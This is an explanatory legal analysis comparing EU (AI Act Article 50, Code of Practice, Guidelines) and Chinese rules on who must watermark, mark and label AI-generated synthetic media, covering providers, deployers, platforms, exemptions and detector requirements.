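# Who must mark and label AI-made fakes under EU and Chinese law

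## The two sets of rules and how they came about

Synthetic media are images, sound recordings, videos and texts that software has generated or altered, often well enough that people mistake them for records of real events. The European Union and China both have laws requiring such material to be identified as artificial. The EU's rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. China's rules are in several instruments, chiefly the 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis" and the 2025 labelling measures. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar algorithms to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes.

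The two governments give partly different reasons for these laws. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), hereafter the Guidelines, describe the purpose of Article 50 as reducing impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud, and protecting democratic processes and trust. Article 1 of the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) puts the "Core Socialist Values" and national security ahead of the rights of citizens. Besides labelling, the Provisions cover real-name registration and the review of what users type in. Labelling in China is therefore one part of a larger system for controlling online content, while in the AI Act it is closer to consumer information.

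### From the system to the viewer

Before viewers see a fake video of a mayor resigning, a company builds a video generator, someone uses it to make the clip, someone publishes the clip, and a platform carries it. One party may take several of these steps, and each law attaches duties to some of them.

EU law covers building the AI system and making and publishing the clip. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for purely personal, non-professional activity. A platform that only carries the clip has no duty under Article 50. Chinese law binds the firms that supply the technology, the services that generate content, the users who publish it, the platforms on which it spreads and the app stores that distribute the tools.

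Both laws distinguish a mark from a label. A mark is machine-readable information in the file or attached to it, which people do not normally notice. A label is a sign that people can see or hear without tools, such as a caption on a video or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) call the label an "explicit label" and the mark an "implicit label". English translations blur the distinction slightly, because the Chinese text uses one word, *biaoshi*, for both, and translators have rendered the hidden kind as "marks", "symbols" and "implicit labels".

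Marks take two main forms, metadata and watermarks. Metadata is information stored in the file, such as the name of the service that generated it. It is easy to add but also easy to lose, since a screenshot creates a new file without it. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound itself, so copies keep it, though heavy editing may damage it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks its signatories for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Chinese measures require metadata but only encourage watermarks.

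### How the EU came to divide the work

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. *New EU AI legislation*, a page by the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), reproduces the original Article 52, an earlier version of today's Article 50. Its one rule on deep fakes required "users" of a system that produced them, meaning the parties operating it, to disclose that the content was artificial. Providers, the makers of AI systems, had to ensure that people knew they were dealing with a machine when they used chatbots and similar systems, but the article did not require anyone to mark output.

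The Council and Parliament then took their positions, and both left the duty to disclose with the user. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, settled its version on 6 December 2022. It rewrote the exceptions and required that people be informed no later than their first exposure to the content. Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Its deep fake rule was narrower than the Commission's in that it covered only depictions of people who seemed to say or do things they had not said or done, made without their consent. It went further than the Commission's by covering text and by requiring users to name whoever had made the content "whenever possible".

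Parliament also wrote a new Article 28b for the companies behind foundation models, the large general models on which many applications run. The transparency rule it applied to makers of generative models was Article 52(1), the rule on chatbots. It included no marking duty, although Article 28b would have been the natural place for one.

The marking duty therefore came out of the trilogues, the negotiations in which Parliament and Council settle a common text with the Commission's help. A more precise date has to be inferred. Article 52, the transparency article, was among the later ones to be agreed. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 24 November, excludes it from the articles that negotiators had provisionally agreed at their second and third rounds. A second Council note with the same title, dated 1 December 2023, contains a draft agreement on the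 deep fake rule. In that draft, "users" have become "deployers", and Parliament's requirements on consent and on naming the maker are gone. The draft also adds a separate duty to disclose AI-made text on matters of public interest and a clause on codes of practice for "the detection and labelling" of artificial content.

The word "detection" in the clause suggests that negotiators already had a provider's duty in view, because the deployer's duty was to inform people, not to make content detectable by software. The last round of negotiations ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. According to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the technical work of January 2024 aligned the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a regulation's articles, with the articles already agreed. The version that member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February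 2024 has a recital on the new duty, which the European Union justifies by the pace of the technology and the need for new ways to trace where information comes from. The marking duty must therefore have entered the text between mid-June and 8 December 2023, most probably in the last weeks of that period.

The EU began with a disclosure duty for operators (deployers) and added a technical duty for the makers of AI systems (providers) more than two years later, which explains much of the final law's shape. Article 50 of the final text, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, sets out both duties. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deep fakes, with a lighter rule for evidently artistic, satirical and similar works. The article's remaining duties cover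 chatbots and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.

Negotiators left the regulation of platforms to a different statute, the Digital Services Act. An EU recital describes the new duties as "particularly relevant" to that act's requirement that very large platforms identify and reduce systemic risks. The negotiators' note of 1 December also contained wording for a recital under which authorities would judge whether content is illegal solely by the rules on illegal content, so a label would not make an unlawful video lawful.

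### Application, the grace period and the guidance

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 50 applies only from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU gave some providers more time to comply. The Commission had proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and the Council of the EU agreed its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026. In April, the Council of the EU (2026) was still discussing a six-month transitional period for providers who had to build marking into existing systems. The final amendments give them four months. According to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to practice*, this transitional period is set out in a new Article 111(4) of the AI Act.

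The grace period covers only the duty of marking and detection, and only for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers of those systems must comply from 2 December 2026. Providers of newer systems get no grace period, and neither do deployers. If an advertising agency uses an older video generator in September 2026 to make a deep fake of a celebrity, the provider may lawfully leave the file unmarked, but the agency must still label it. Deployers need not retroactively label content generated before 2 August, although the Commission encourages them to do so where they can.

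Two guidance documents came out in the last weeks before the EU rules began to apply. The first is the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Code). SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026) reported the second draft in March, and the Commission released the final text on 10 June 2026. The Commission's notice, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), describes the Code as voluntary. The underlying requirements still bind everyone in scope, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have assessed the Code as adequate, so a company that signs it may rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets Article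 50, and it may receive more requests for information from the authorities.

The second document is the Guidelines, dated 20 July 2026, thirteen days before Article 50 began to apply. The European Commission uses them to interpret the article's terms and work through examples, but says they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably follow the Guidelines in ordinary cases. A court could still read the article differently, and a provider that had relied on the Commission's interpretation would then have to change its practices.

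### How China's rules accumulated

China had binding rules on deep synthesis in force more than three years before Article 50 applied, built up through successive regulations. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on deep synthesis in January 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) reprints the regulator's explanatory note in Chinese below its translation. In the note, the regulator named several earlier instruments, including the 2019 rules on online audio and video services. It said these older rules already covered the use of deep learning and virtual reality to make audio and video, but the field needed a systematic regulation that spelled out the duties of services and users. The regulator also gave specific harms as reasons, including defamation and fraud by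 people impersonating others.

The draft already had the pairing of a hidden mark and a visible label. The government adopted the final provisions on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. A comparison of the two texts shows that the drafters mostly retreated from the stricter ideas:

- The draft counted firms that only supply technology as deep synthesis service providers. The final provisions treat them as a separate group, "technical supporters".
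- The draft required visible labels for a list of services without further condition. The final text requires them where such services might confuse or mislead the public.
- The draft obliged a service that discovered an unlabelled item to stop transmitting it until it carried a label. The final text has no such article.
- The draft set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for many breaches. The final text refers to the penalties in other laws.

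The final text is stricter in one respect, since it forbids any organisation or individual from deleting, altering or concealing the labels and marks. The ban applies even to people who have no other role in making or spreading the content.

Measures on generative AI services followed in 2023, after chatbots and image generators had become mass products. The government issued the labelling measures on 7 March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. They cite the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures as their basis, and they add to the older rules rather than replacing them. The 2022 deep synthesis provisions required services to attach a hidden sign to their output but did not specify what it should contain. The 2025 measures require the sign to be in the file's metadata and to include the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. They also fill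 the largest gap in the 2022 provisions, which have no article on platforms that only carry other people's clips. Such platforms must now check uploaded files for signs of AI generation.

The measures also require service providers to follow "mandatory national standards", in this case GB 45438-2025, which took effect on the same day as the measures. The detailed technical requirements are therefore compulsory in China, whereas the EU makes the duty itself law but puts the technical detail in a Code that companies may decline to sign. The EU is more specific about penalties, at least on paper. The AI Act sets its own maximum fine for breaches of Article 50, 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but the Chinese provisions and measures contain no scale of fines and refer the regulator to other legislation.

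| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Parties it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | Applies from 2 August 2026; marking by older systems from 2 December 2026 | Binding | Providers and deployers |
| The Code (EU) | Published 10 June 2026 | Voluntary | Providers and deployers that sign it |
| The Guidelines (EU) | 20 July 2026 | Non-binding | None |
| Rules on online audio and video (China) | 2019 | Binding | Online audio and video services and their users |
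| Deep synthesis provisions (China) | In force 10 January 2023 | Binding | Deep synthesis service providers, technical supporters, users, app stores |
| Generative AI measures (China) | 2023 | Binding | Generative AI services |
| Labelling measures (China) | In force 1 September 2025 | Binding | Generation services, dissemination platforms, app stores, users |
| Standard GB 45438-2025 (China) | In force 1 September 2025 | Binding | Service providers that must label or mark |

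## Provider, deployer and those who are neither in EU law

Article 50 gives duties only to providers and deployers. The AI Act also has other roles, which the EU modelled largely on its product law, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains. An importer, for example, brings a system with a foreign company's name onto the EU market, and a distributor passes a system along the supply chain. Neither has duties under Article 50, so if a Dutch firm imports an American video generator that still carries the American brand, the American company has to mark the videos.

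### Who is a provider

Under Article 3(3) a provider may be a person, a company, a public authority or any other body. The full wording, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, comes down to three conditions:

- It develops an AI system or has one developed. A bank that orders a video generator from a software studio can be the provider without having written any code.
- It places the system on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means supplying the system in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. Putting into service means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself in the EU.
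- It does this under its own name or trademark. Whether it charges money makes no difference.

A company can therefore be a provider without selling anything. The European Commission's Guidelines give the example of a company or public authority that builds a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name.

Many applications run on a model that another company trained. Under the Act, the maker of such an application is a "downstream provider" and has the same duties as any other provider. It may rely on marking that the model's maker has built in, but it must still be able to show that the marking meets the legal standard. A business customer that connects a finished generator to its own processes without changing the generator does not become a provider.

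A customer that changes the system may become a provider. The European Commission gives the example of a company that modifies a generator already on the market, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. That company is the provider of a new system, while the first provider stays responsible for the original.

The example combines a modification with a new name, so it does not settle what happens when a company changes only the name. The law firm Reed Smith advises businesses to consider whether "white-labelling" (selling another company's product under one's own brand) could make them providers. The wording of Article 3(3) suggests that a seller who has only replaced a logo is not a provider, since it has neither developed the system nor had it developed. A seller who had the supplier build the product to order would more likely be one.

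### Deployers and the meaning of "authority"

The key words in Article 3(4)'s definition of deployer are "under its authority". The Act does not define authority, so who counts as a deployer depends largely on how the Commission interprets the word.

According to the European Commission, an organisation has authority over a system if it takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it does so, including the output. It must decide what the system is for and how to use it, but need not control the technology. An advertising agency that types prompts into a generator on somebody else's servers is the deployer even though it controls very little of the generator, because it chose to use the system, chose the purpose and decides what to do with the videos. If authority required technical control, hardly any customer of an online service would be a deployer.

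Under the same test, an animator on the agency's staff is not a separate deployer, because she works under the agency's instructions and control. The agency also remains the deployer if it hires a freelancer to operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility. But a freelancer who picks his own tools and sells finished videos would be the deployer himself, because the European Commission counts freelance work as professional activity.

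A client that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it makes no decisions about whether and how the agency uses AI and has no control over that use. The answer is less clear when the client is more involved, as many are. A drinks company might ask for a synthetic version of a dead film star, choose the voice and approve every cut. It would then have decided that the agency will use AI and for what purpose, while the agency would still operate the system. Article 3(4) does not limit a system to one deployer, so both could be required to add the label. They would do well to agree in writing which of them does so.

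One company can be both provider and deployer. A film studio that builds a generator and makes deep fakes with it must mark the files and label the deep fakes.

### Companies outside the EU

*Article 2*, the Act's provision on scope, covers providers that place a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers based in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if people use their system's output in the EU.

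The rule on output exists to prevent evasion. The European Commission's *Recital 22* gives the example of an EU company that contracts work to a company abroad, which runs a high-risk AI system there and sends back only the results. The system never enters the EU market. *Article 2* extends the rule to every kind of AI system, including video generators. A blog commentary, *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, describes the rule as new and far-reaching, and notes that it applies to AI systems but not to general-purpose models.

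Taken literally, the rule would catch almost anyone whose fake reached a phone in Europe. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out a mismatch in the drafting. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, but the article requires only that it "is used" there. The article is the binding text. The European Commission has nevertheless settled on a reading close to the recital:

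- A foreign deployer has to comply if it foresees that its output will spread in the EU, for example because it directs or authorises distribution there. It does not have to comply if the content arrives through channels that it could neither foresee nor control.
- A foreign provider that has not put its system on the EU market does not come under Article 50 merely because of incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of the output. Authorities may still treat the output itself as non-compliant.

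Suppose a studio in Brazil makes a deep fake of a singer for a local television advertisement, and a viewer records it and sends it to friends in Lisbon. EU law does not require the studio to label the deep fake. The studio would have to label it if it posted the advertisement on an open website, because the Commission counts posting on the globally accessible internet as authorising distribution in the EU. Reed Smith likewise expects that a non-EU business with a global audience will struggle to argue that it could not foresee use in the EU. In practice, the foreseeability test mostly helps those who publish offline or behind access controls.

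As worded, *Article 2* covers deployers based in the EU wherever people use the output, so an agency in Madrid must label a deep fake it makes solely for viewers in Mexico.

### Private persons

The AI Act excludes private use in two places. The definition of deployer leaves it out, and Article 2(10) frees people from deployers' obligations when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". The European Commission takes "purely" to mean that the person must be acting in a capacity that is both personal and non-professional. Its examples of excluded use include deep fakes of one's own household, students' AI-written homework and deep fakes that individuals spread on social media, so the result need not stay private. Someone who fakes a video of a mayor resigning and posts it out of spite therefore does not have to label it under Article 50, however many people watch it.

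The exclusion is probably meant to keep the law proportionate. The AI Act is mainly product regulation, with market surveillance authorities and fines in the millions, and is poorly suited to people who make birthday cards. The exclusion relieves only the deployer. In another of the European Commission's examples, a customer who makes deep fakes for a personal Christmas card need not label them, but the provider of the generator must still mark them. Other laws, such as criminal law on intimate images, still apply. But if a private person doesn't label a fake, viewers depend on a platform or someone else to read the mark and tell them it is fake.

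A court could interpret the exclusion more narrowly than the Guidelines do. Publishing a political fake to strangers is not obviously a "purely personal" activity in the way that making a family card is.

The exclusion does not cover people who act for a professional deployer, since their use counts as the deployer's own. If a political party directs a volunteer to make a deep fake of an opponent, the party would probably have to label it, but nobody would have to if the volunteer made the same video on his own initiative.

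### When a hobby starts to earn money

The European Commission treats an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit through it, or if it forms part of a profession, business, trade, occupation or freelance work. The Commission confirms on its question-and-answer page that anyone who meets either condition is a deployer.

For example, a student who posts realistic AI videos of footballers on a channel and earns nothing from them does not have to label them. This is still true if a follower sends her 20 euros once, because that economic benefit is not regular. If the platform later starts paying her a share of its advertising revenue every month, she becomes a deployer and must label her new deep fakes.

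The Commission has set no minimum amount or period, so a few euros a month might be enough, and it is unclear after how many payments the benefit becomes regular. It is also unclear whether costs count. If she receives 30 euros a month and spends 50 on subscriptions, she has an income but no profit, and "economic benefit" could mean income or profit.

Her older videos are an even harder case, because they keep earning money after she becomes a deployer. The definition of a deployer depends on use of the AI system, and her use was private when she made those videos, which suggests that she need not label them now. A regulator could argue that the relevant activity is the channel as a whole. Someone who starts a channel as a business has less room to argue that the use was private, since the work is part of a business before it earns any money.

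Income is a workable test because payments leave records, and people who earn money from deep fakes can reasonably be expected to learn the rule about them. But it is a poor measure of harm. A channel with 200 viewers and a small monthly income has a duty that an anonymous account with two million viewers may not have. Viewers usually can't tell whether an account earns anything, so they can't infer much from a missing label, because the video may be authentic or its maker may be exempt.

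### Open-source software, bare models and research

Free and open-source licences let anyone use, modify and redistribute software. Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts systems released under these licences, but not those that fall under Article 50. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exception for open-source systems "surprisingly limited". A company that gives away an open-source video generator has the same duty to mark the output as one that sells a closed product. Pure amateurs may be exempt for a separate reason, since "placing on the market" presupposes a commercial activity.

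According to the European Commission, someone who publishes free and open-source components, rather than a complete system, has no duties under Article 50. Components are software, data, models or tools that others can build into a system. The most important is the trained model, a file of numbers that produces nothing until someone adds software to run it. A developer that publishes only an image model has no marking duty, but a company that builds the model into an app and offers the app under its own name does.

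The law thus puts the duty on whoever turns a model into a finished system, which makes sense because a model's maker may not know what others will build with it. This works as long as that person is a professional. A studio that downloads a model and builds an in-house generator becomes both provider and deployer, and has to mark and label. But a private person can download the same model, run it at home without any marking, and post a fake video of the mayor resigning. The model's maker is not the provider of a system and the person who posts is not a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require anyone to mark or label the video.

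This person could arguably be a provider himself, because "putting into service" includes own use and Article 2(10) exempts private persons only from the obligations of deployers. But a provider must act under its own name or trademark, which does not fit someone running software on a home computer well. Authorities would also have great difficulty finding him.

The European Commission tries to narrow this gap by encouraging makers of generative models to build marking into the model itself, which would also help the companies that build on it. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, marking may "where appropriate" form part of the risk reduction that Article 55 requires. Marking could therefore be mandatory in some cases, but only for those models.

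The Act also excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research, and their output. Psychologists can therefore test whether volunteers recognise a deep fake without first labelling it, which would ruin the experiment. If they later put the same clip in a promotional film, the exclusion no longer covers it.

### Platforms, hosts and broadcasters

A deployer is someone who uses an AI system, so the European Commission does not regard hosts, online platforms and broadcasters as deployers if they only pass on what others have made. They can also voluntarily label someone else's video without becoming deployers or taking on new duties under the Act.

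A carrier can become a provider or deployer if it does more than carry other people's content. A platform that builds an image generator into its service may be the provider of that generator, and a platform that makes its own advertisements with AI is a deployer. A broadcaster that shows a deep fake made by a private person remains a carrier, though media law or professional codes may require it to label the clip.

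Leaving carriers out means they need not investigate how every upload was made. It also fits with Article 2(5), which preserves the Digital Services Act's rules on when intermediaries are liable for other people's content. Barata Mir (2025) argued in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper published by the technology industry association CCIA, that platforms which only host AI-made content should keep their exemption, because liability rests with the user who generates or posts it. That holds for professional users, but Article 50 places no duty on private users. If a private person posts a deep fake and a platform merely carries it, the article requires no one to tell the viewers.

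A label can also be lost when one professional passes a deep fake to another. An agency may label a deep fake correctly and deliver it to fifty websites, one of which crops out the label. That website is not a deployer, so it has not breached Article 50. The European Commission expects the agency to take proportionate steps to keep the label visible, such as adding terms to its contracts with distribution partners, but those contracts do not bind a stranger who copies the deep fake from one of the sites. The Commission also strongly encourages carriers to preserve marks and labels, but they may choose not to unless another law, such as the Digital Services Act, requires them to act.

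## The EU provider's duty to mark output and make it detectable

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. If a private person uses a company's generator to make a fake video of a mayor resigning and posts it, the company must have marked the file, even though neither the person nor the platform that carries the video has to label it.

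The duty covers more than deep fakes. Article 50(2) applies whether or not the content could deceive anyone, so an AI-made cartoon dragon or pop song needs marks just as the fake mayor does. The European Commission also includes virtual reality and mixed works, such as a real photograph into which an AI system has inserted a person. If a generated video has sound, the provider must mark both the pictures and the sound.

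### The same duty for satire, art and private use

The provider's duty to mark output is not relaxed for art, satire or private use. The lighter disclosure rule for art and satire is in Article 50(4), which covers deployers, and it limits only the obligations "set out in this paragraph". Article 50(2), which sets the provider's duty, has no such rule. The exclusion for private use also relieves only deployers. Suppose a television comedian and a teenager use the same generator to make deep fakes of the prime minister singing. The provider must mark both files, even though the comedian may disclose his in a way that doesn't spoil the sketch and the teenager, who made hers for friends, need not disclose it at all.

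A uniform rule suits providers because they usually can't tell whether a user wants a clip for a joke or for a fraud, and the same clip may serve for both. Viewers don't notice the mark, so it doesn't interfere with a work as a caption might, which removes the main reason for treating art more gently. Privacy is a better objection, since a hidden mark in every file could in principle identify the person who made it. The European Commission says that the duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose.

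### Why a mark needs a detector

Article 50(2) requires providers both to mark their output and to make it detectable. According to the European Commission, a provider that does only one of these does not comply. Software can find a watermark only if it is set up to look for it. If the provider marks every video but gives nobody the means to read the mark, the mark does not help a journalist who receives the fake video of the mayor. If the video has no mark, the journalist must guess from the traces that generation happens to leave in the file. The Code's drafters did not consider this method, called forensic detection, mature enough to meet the legal standard.

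The provider must therefore make a means of detection available to anyone who may see or hear the content, and its results must be human-readable. Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". For marks, the European Commission takes this to mean the moment when someone who wants to verify the content opens the detector. That stretches the wording, since a person who scrolls past the fake mayor has been exposed to it in the ordinary sense and learns nothing. But on a stricter reading, every mark would have to work like a label, and the separate labelling duty in Article 50(4) would add little. Article 50(2) gives people a way to check content, but a viewer, a fact-checker or a platform has to use it.

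Providers may get the detector, like the marks, from the maker of the underlying model or a specialist firm, but they remain responsible for it.

### The four qualities and their limits

The marks and the detector together must have four qualities, which the European Commission defines roughly as follows:

- **Effective:** the detector finds the provider's marks and enables people to distinguish the system's output from other content.
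- **Reliable:** it does so accurately in normal conditions and for all the kinds of content the system makes. A detector that recognises generated landscapes but misses portraits is unreliable, and so is one that flags real photographs.
- **Robust:** it stays accurate after common alterations and under deliberate attack.
- **Interoperable:** marks and detectors work across different systems and companies, whichever technique each provider has chosen.

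Providers must meet these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the costs and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a start-up can't argue that its own engineers don't know how to add a watermark. But no provider has to use a technique that nobody has developed. "State of the art" means accepted good practice, not the latest experimental techniques. It changes over time, so a watermark that is good enough in 2026 may not be in 2029. Costs are relevant where a further measure would do little to help people recognise AI-made content.

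None of this gives engineers a numerical target. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), a critique from March, before the final Code, objected that the Act's recital on marking lists candidate techniques but no formats, protocols or measurement criteria, which leaves providers without a clear path to compliance. The Code has since addressed the part about techniques but has done much less about measurement.

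### Which marks the Code requires

The first part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) contains the measures for providers. Measures worded with "will" are mandatory for signatories, while those worded with "encouraged" or "may" are optional. The Code generally requires two layers of marking (signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark), on the premise that no single technique yet has all four qualities for most content.

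In the metadata, the provider records that the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and adds a time stamp and a cryptographic signature. The signature lets software verify who made the record and whether anyone has changed it since. What a signatory must do depends on the medium:

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, images, video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file format such as PDF or Word | Required | Required from 200 tokens |
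| Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, from 200 tokens | Not possible | Required |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required |
| Output that cannot leave a physical product, such as a car's navigation system | One layer is enough | One layer is enough |

A token is a word or a fragment of a word, so 200 tokens make a fairly long paragraph. The threshold follows from how text watermarks work. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that at each step a language model has several acceptable next words, and a secret key makes it slightly favour some of them. The text reads normally, but a detector with the same key can count how often the favoured words occur. A short answer has too few choices to count, and in highly predictable text the model has hardly any choice.

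The two kinds of text in the table can overlap. The Code's glossary lists HTML files as an example of text in a container and text shown on a website as an example of free-form text, but most websites consist of HTML files. A provider whose system exports finished web pages should probably add both layers.

The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA meets the criteria. C2PA is a specification from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, for attaching a signed record of a file's origin and edits. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, found that the current specifications don't achieve their claimed security goals. It advises against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures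 or legal evidence. A mark that only tells viewers a picture is AI-made need not meet the standard of courtroom evidence, but the Code does require the metadata to be "secure and tamper-evident", and if IPTC is right, signatories have no alternative to C2PA.

The signed record may be very brief. The European Commission only encourages signatories to add the name of the system, the provider and the time of generation, whereas the Chinese measures require the service's name or code. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) complained that the second draft covered privacy in its passages on watermarks and logging but not in the one on signed metadata. Under the final text, the richer metadata should contain no privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. But the final text does not settle what counts as personal data in signed metadata, which WITNESS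 had also said people disagree about.

Some other requirements became weaker during drafting. According to the law firm Freshfields, the first draft required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary". A fingerprint is a compact description of a picture or recording, which the provider stores and later compares with files people submit. A log keeps the output word for word. Both methods are now optional, and neither is enough on its own. The second draft also required audio, images and video to carry a watermark that anyone could read. In the final Code, such a watermark is one of several ways to make detectors work together.

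### The detector

Signatories must offer a free detector for each kind of mark they use. The detector can be a public specification that others use to build their own tool, a downloadable program, or an online service. If the service is expensive to run, a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of files, but it may not charge authorities, media, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society organisations.

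The general public must have access to the detector for any content it may encounter. For free-form text, however, the European Commission allows signatories to reserve the detector for verified experts until better methods become established, because text watermarks are less reliable and could produce misleading results. A teacher who suspects that a pupil's essay is AI-written may therefore be unable to check it unless her school obtains access as an educational organisation. There is good reason for the restriction. Nemecek and colleagues recount that OpenAI built a text watermark but decided in 2024 not to release it, partly because even a low rate of false alarms would wrongly flag large volumes of text.

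The detector must also show whether it found metadata, a watermark or something else, and users must be able to download a signed copy of the result. The provider must delete submitted files immediately after the check. If it replaces a detector, the new one must still detect old marks, and a company that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities. Any mark can get lost as a file circulates, so a negative result does not prove that content is authentic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as evidence when present but uninformative when absent.

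A practical difficulty remains for anyone who receives a clip from an unknown source. Each watermark has its own detector, so the recipient may have to try one company's tool after another. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to deal with this, and they can choose between several solutions:

- a standard access method that sends a query to the right detectors and lets shared tools interpret the answers;
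- a "signpost", a publicly readable sign in the content that tells people which detector to use;
- a joint detector run by a group of signatories, which others may join;
- another solution that works comparably well.

Signatories must follow an established standard for metadata from the start. The signpost seems the most useful option for images and video because software could read it without contacting every provider, but it also has to remain in the file.

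### Testing and preserving the marks

Signatories must test their marks and detectors before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards, in conditions like those of real use. They measure how often the detector is wrong on both their own output and other content, then repeat the measurement on files after typical processing, such as compression, and on files that someone has deliberately attacked. The test files should vary in length, size and subject, and as far as possible the provider should not have used them to develop the system.

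The Code's weak point is that it sets no clear standard for how well marks and detectors must perform. It requires "low error rates" without saying how low, and it has no numerical measure of effectiveness, only an assessment of whether people understand the results. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own, and they can choose whether to involve outside experts. Authorities can request the documentation and access to the marks and detectors, so in principle the results can be examined independently. But the testing measure does not oblige signatories to publish the results, although WITNESS had called for stronger public reporting. Companies could therefore use very different standards for a good watermark without outsiders easily noticing.

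The Code's rules on preserving marks mainly concern metadata. If a user uploads a marked image and asks a second company's system to animate it, that company must, where feasible, keep the existing metadata and not deliberately strip it. Signatories must also forbid users from removing or tampering with metadata marks, except for purposes such as security research. For open-source systems, a notice in the documentation is enough, since a ban would conflict with a licence that lets people change the software. Signatories may not sell or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. Like the Guidelines, the Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

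### Editing that needs no mark

Article 50(2) has three exceptions. A provider need not mark output where the system merely assists with standard editing, where it does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning, or where the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The first two overlap, and the European Commission illustrates them together. The examples below come from its lists:

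| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling | Summarising a text |
| Translating a text | Rewriting a text so that its style, structure and meaning change |
| Blurring a face | Replacing a face |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Removing a person so that the picture's meaning changes |
| Minor colour correction | Changing a person's skin colour |
| Transcribing a conversation | Synthesising realistic speech in a particular person's voice |

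The provider's duty to mark an edit depends on whether the edit affects the content's meaning, style or intent, not on how much of the work the machine does. The provider need not mark a translation, even though the machine writes every word, because the meaning is supposed to stay the same. Swapping a face may alter only a small part of a picture, but it changes whom the picture shows.

The examples don't clearly cover some cases. Translating a politician's speech into subtitles requires no mark, but dubbing it in a synthetic copy of her voice presumably does, even if the words are the same. The list of minor edits includes obscuring a background, but removing a crowd of protesters from behind a minister changes what viewers learn about the event, so it seems to require a mark.

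The exception applies to individual outputs, not to the whole system. The provider of a photo app that can fix red-eye and swap faces must mark the face swaps but may leave the red-eye corrections unmarked. Many tools now accept free-form instructions, so the provider can't always know in advance which kind of edit the user will request. Marking everything would be simpler, and the exceptions do not forbid it, but a detector could then flag a real photograph with a small correction as AI-manipulated. Text watermarks already have this effect. Nemecek and colleagues report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, acknowledges that human-written text edited by Claude also carries its watermark.

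### Code, factories and moments that nobody records

The European Commission has interpreted Article 50(2) to exclude further kinds of output. It reasons that the article exists to help people distinguish artificial content, so content that people do not see or act on falls outside its purpose. Providers need not mark messages that pass only between machines, very short output such as single words and image captions, or intermediate material in closed production workflows. If an animation studio generates forty trial versions of a scene in such a workflow, the provider need not have the system mark them, but the final AI output needs a mark.

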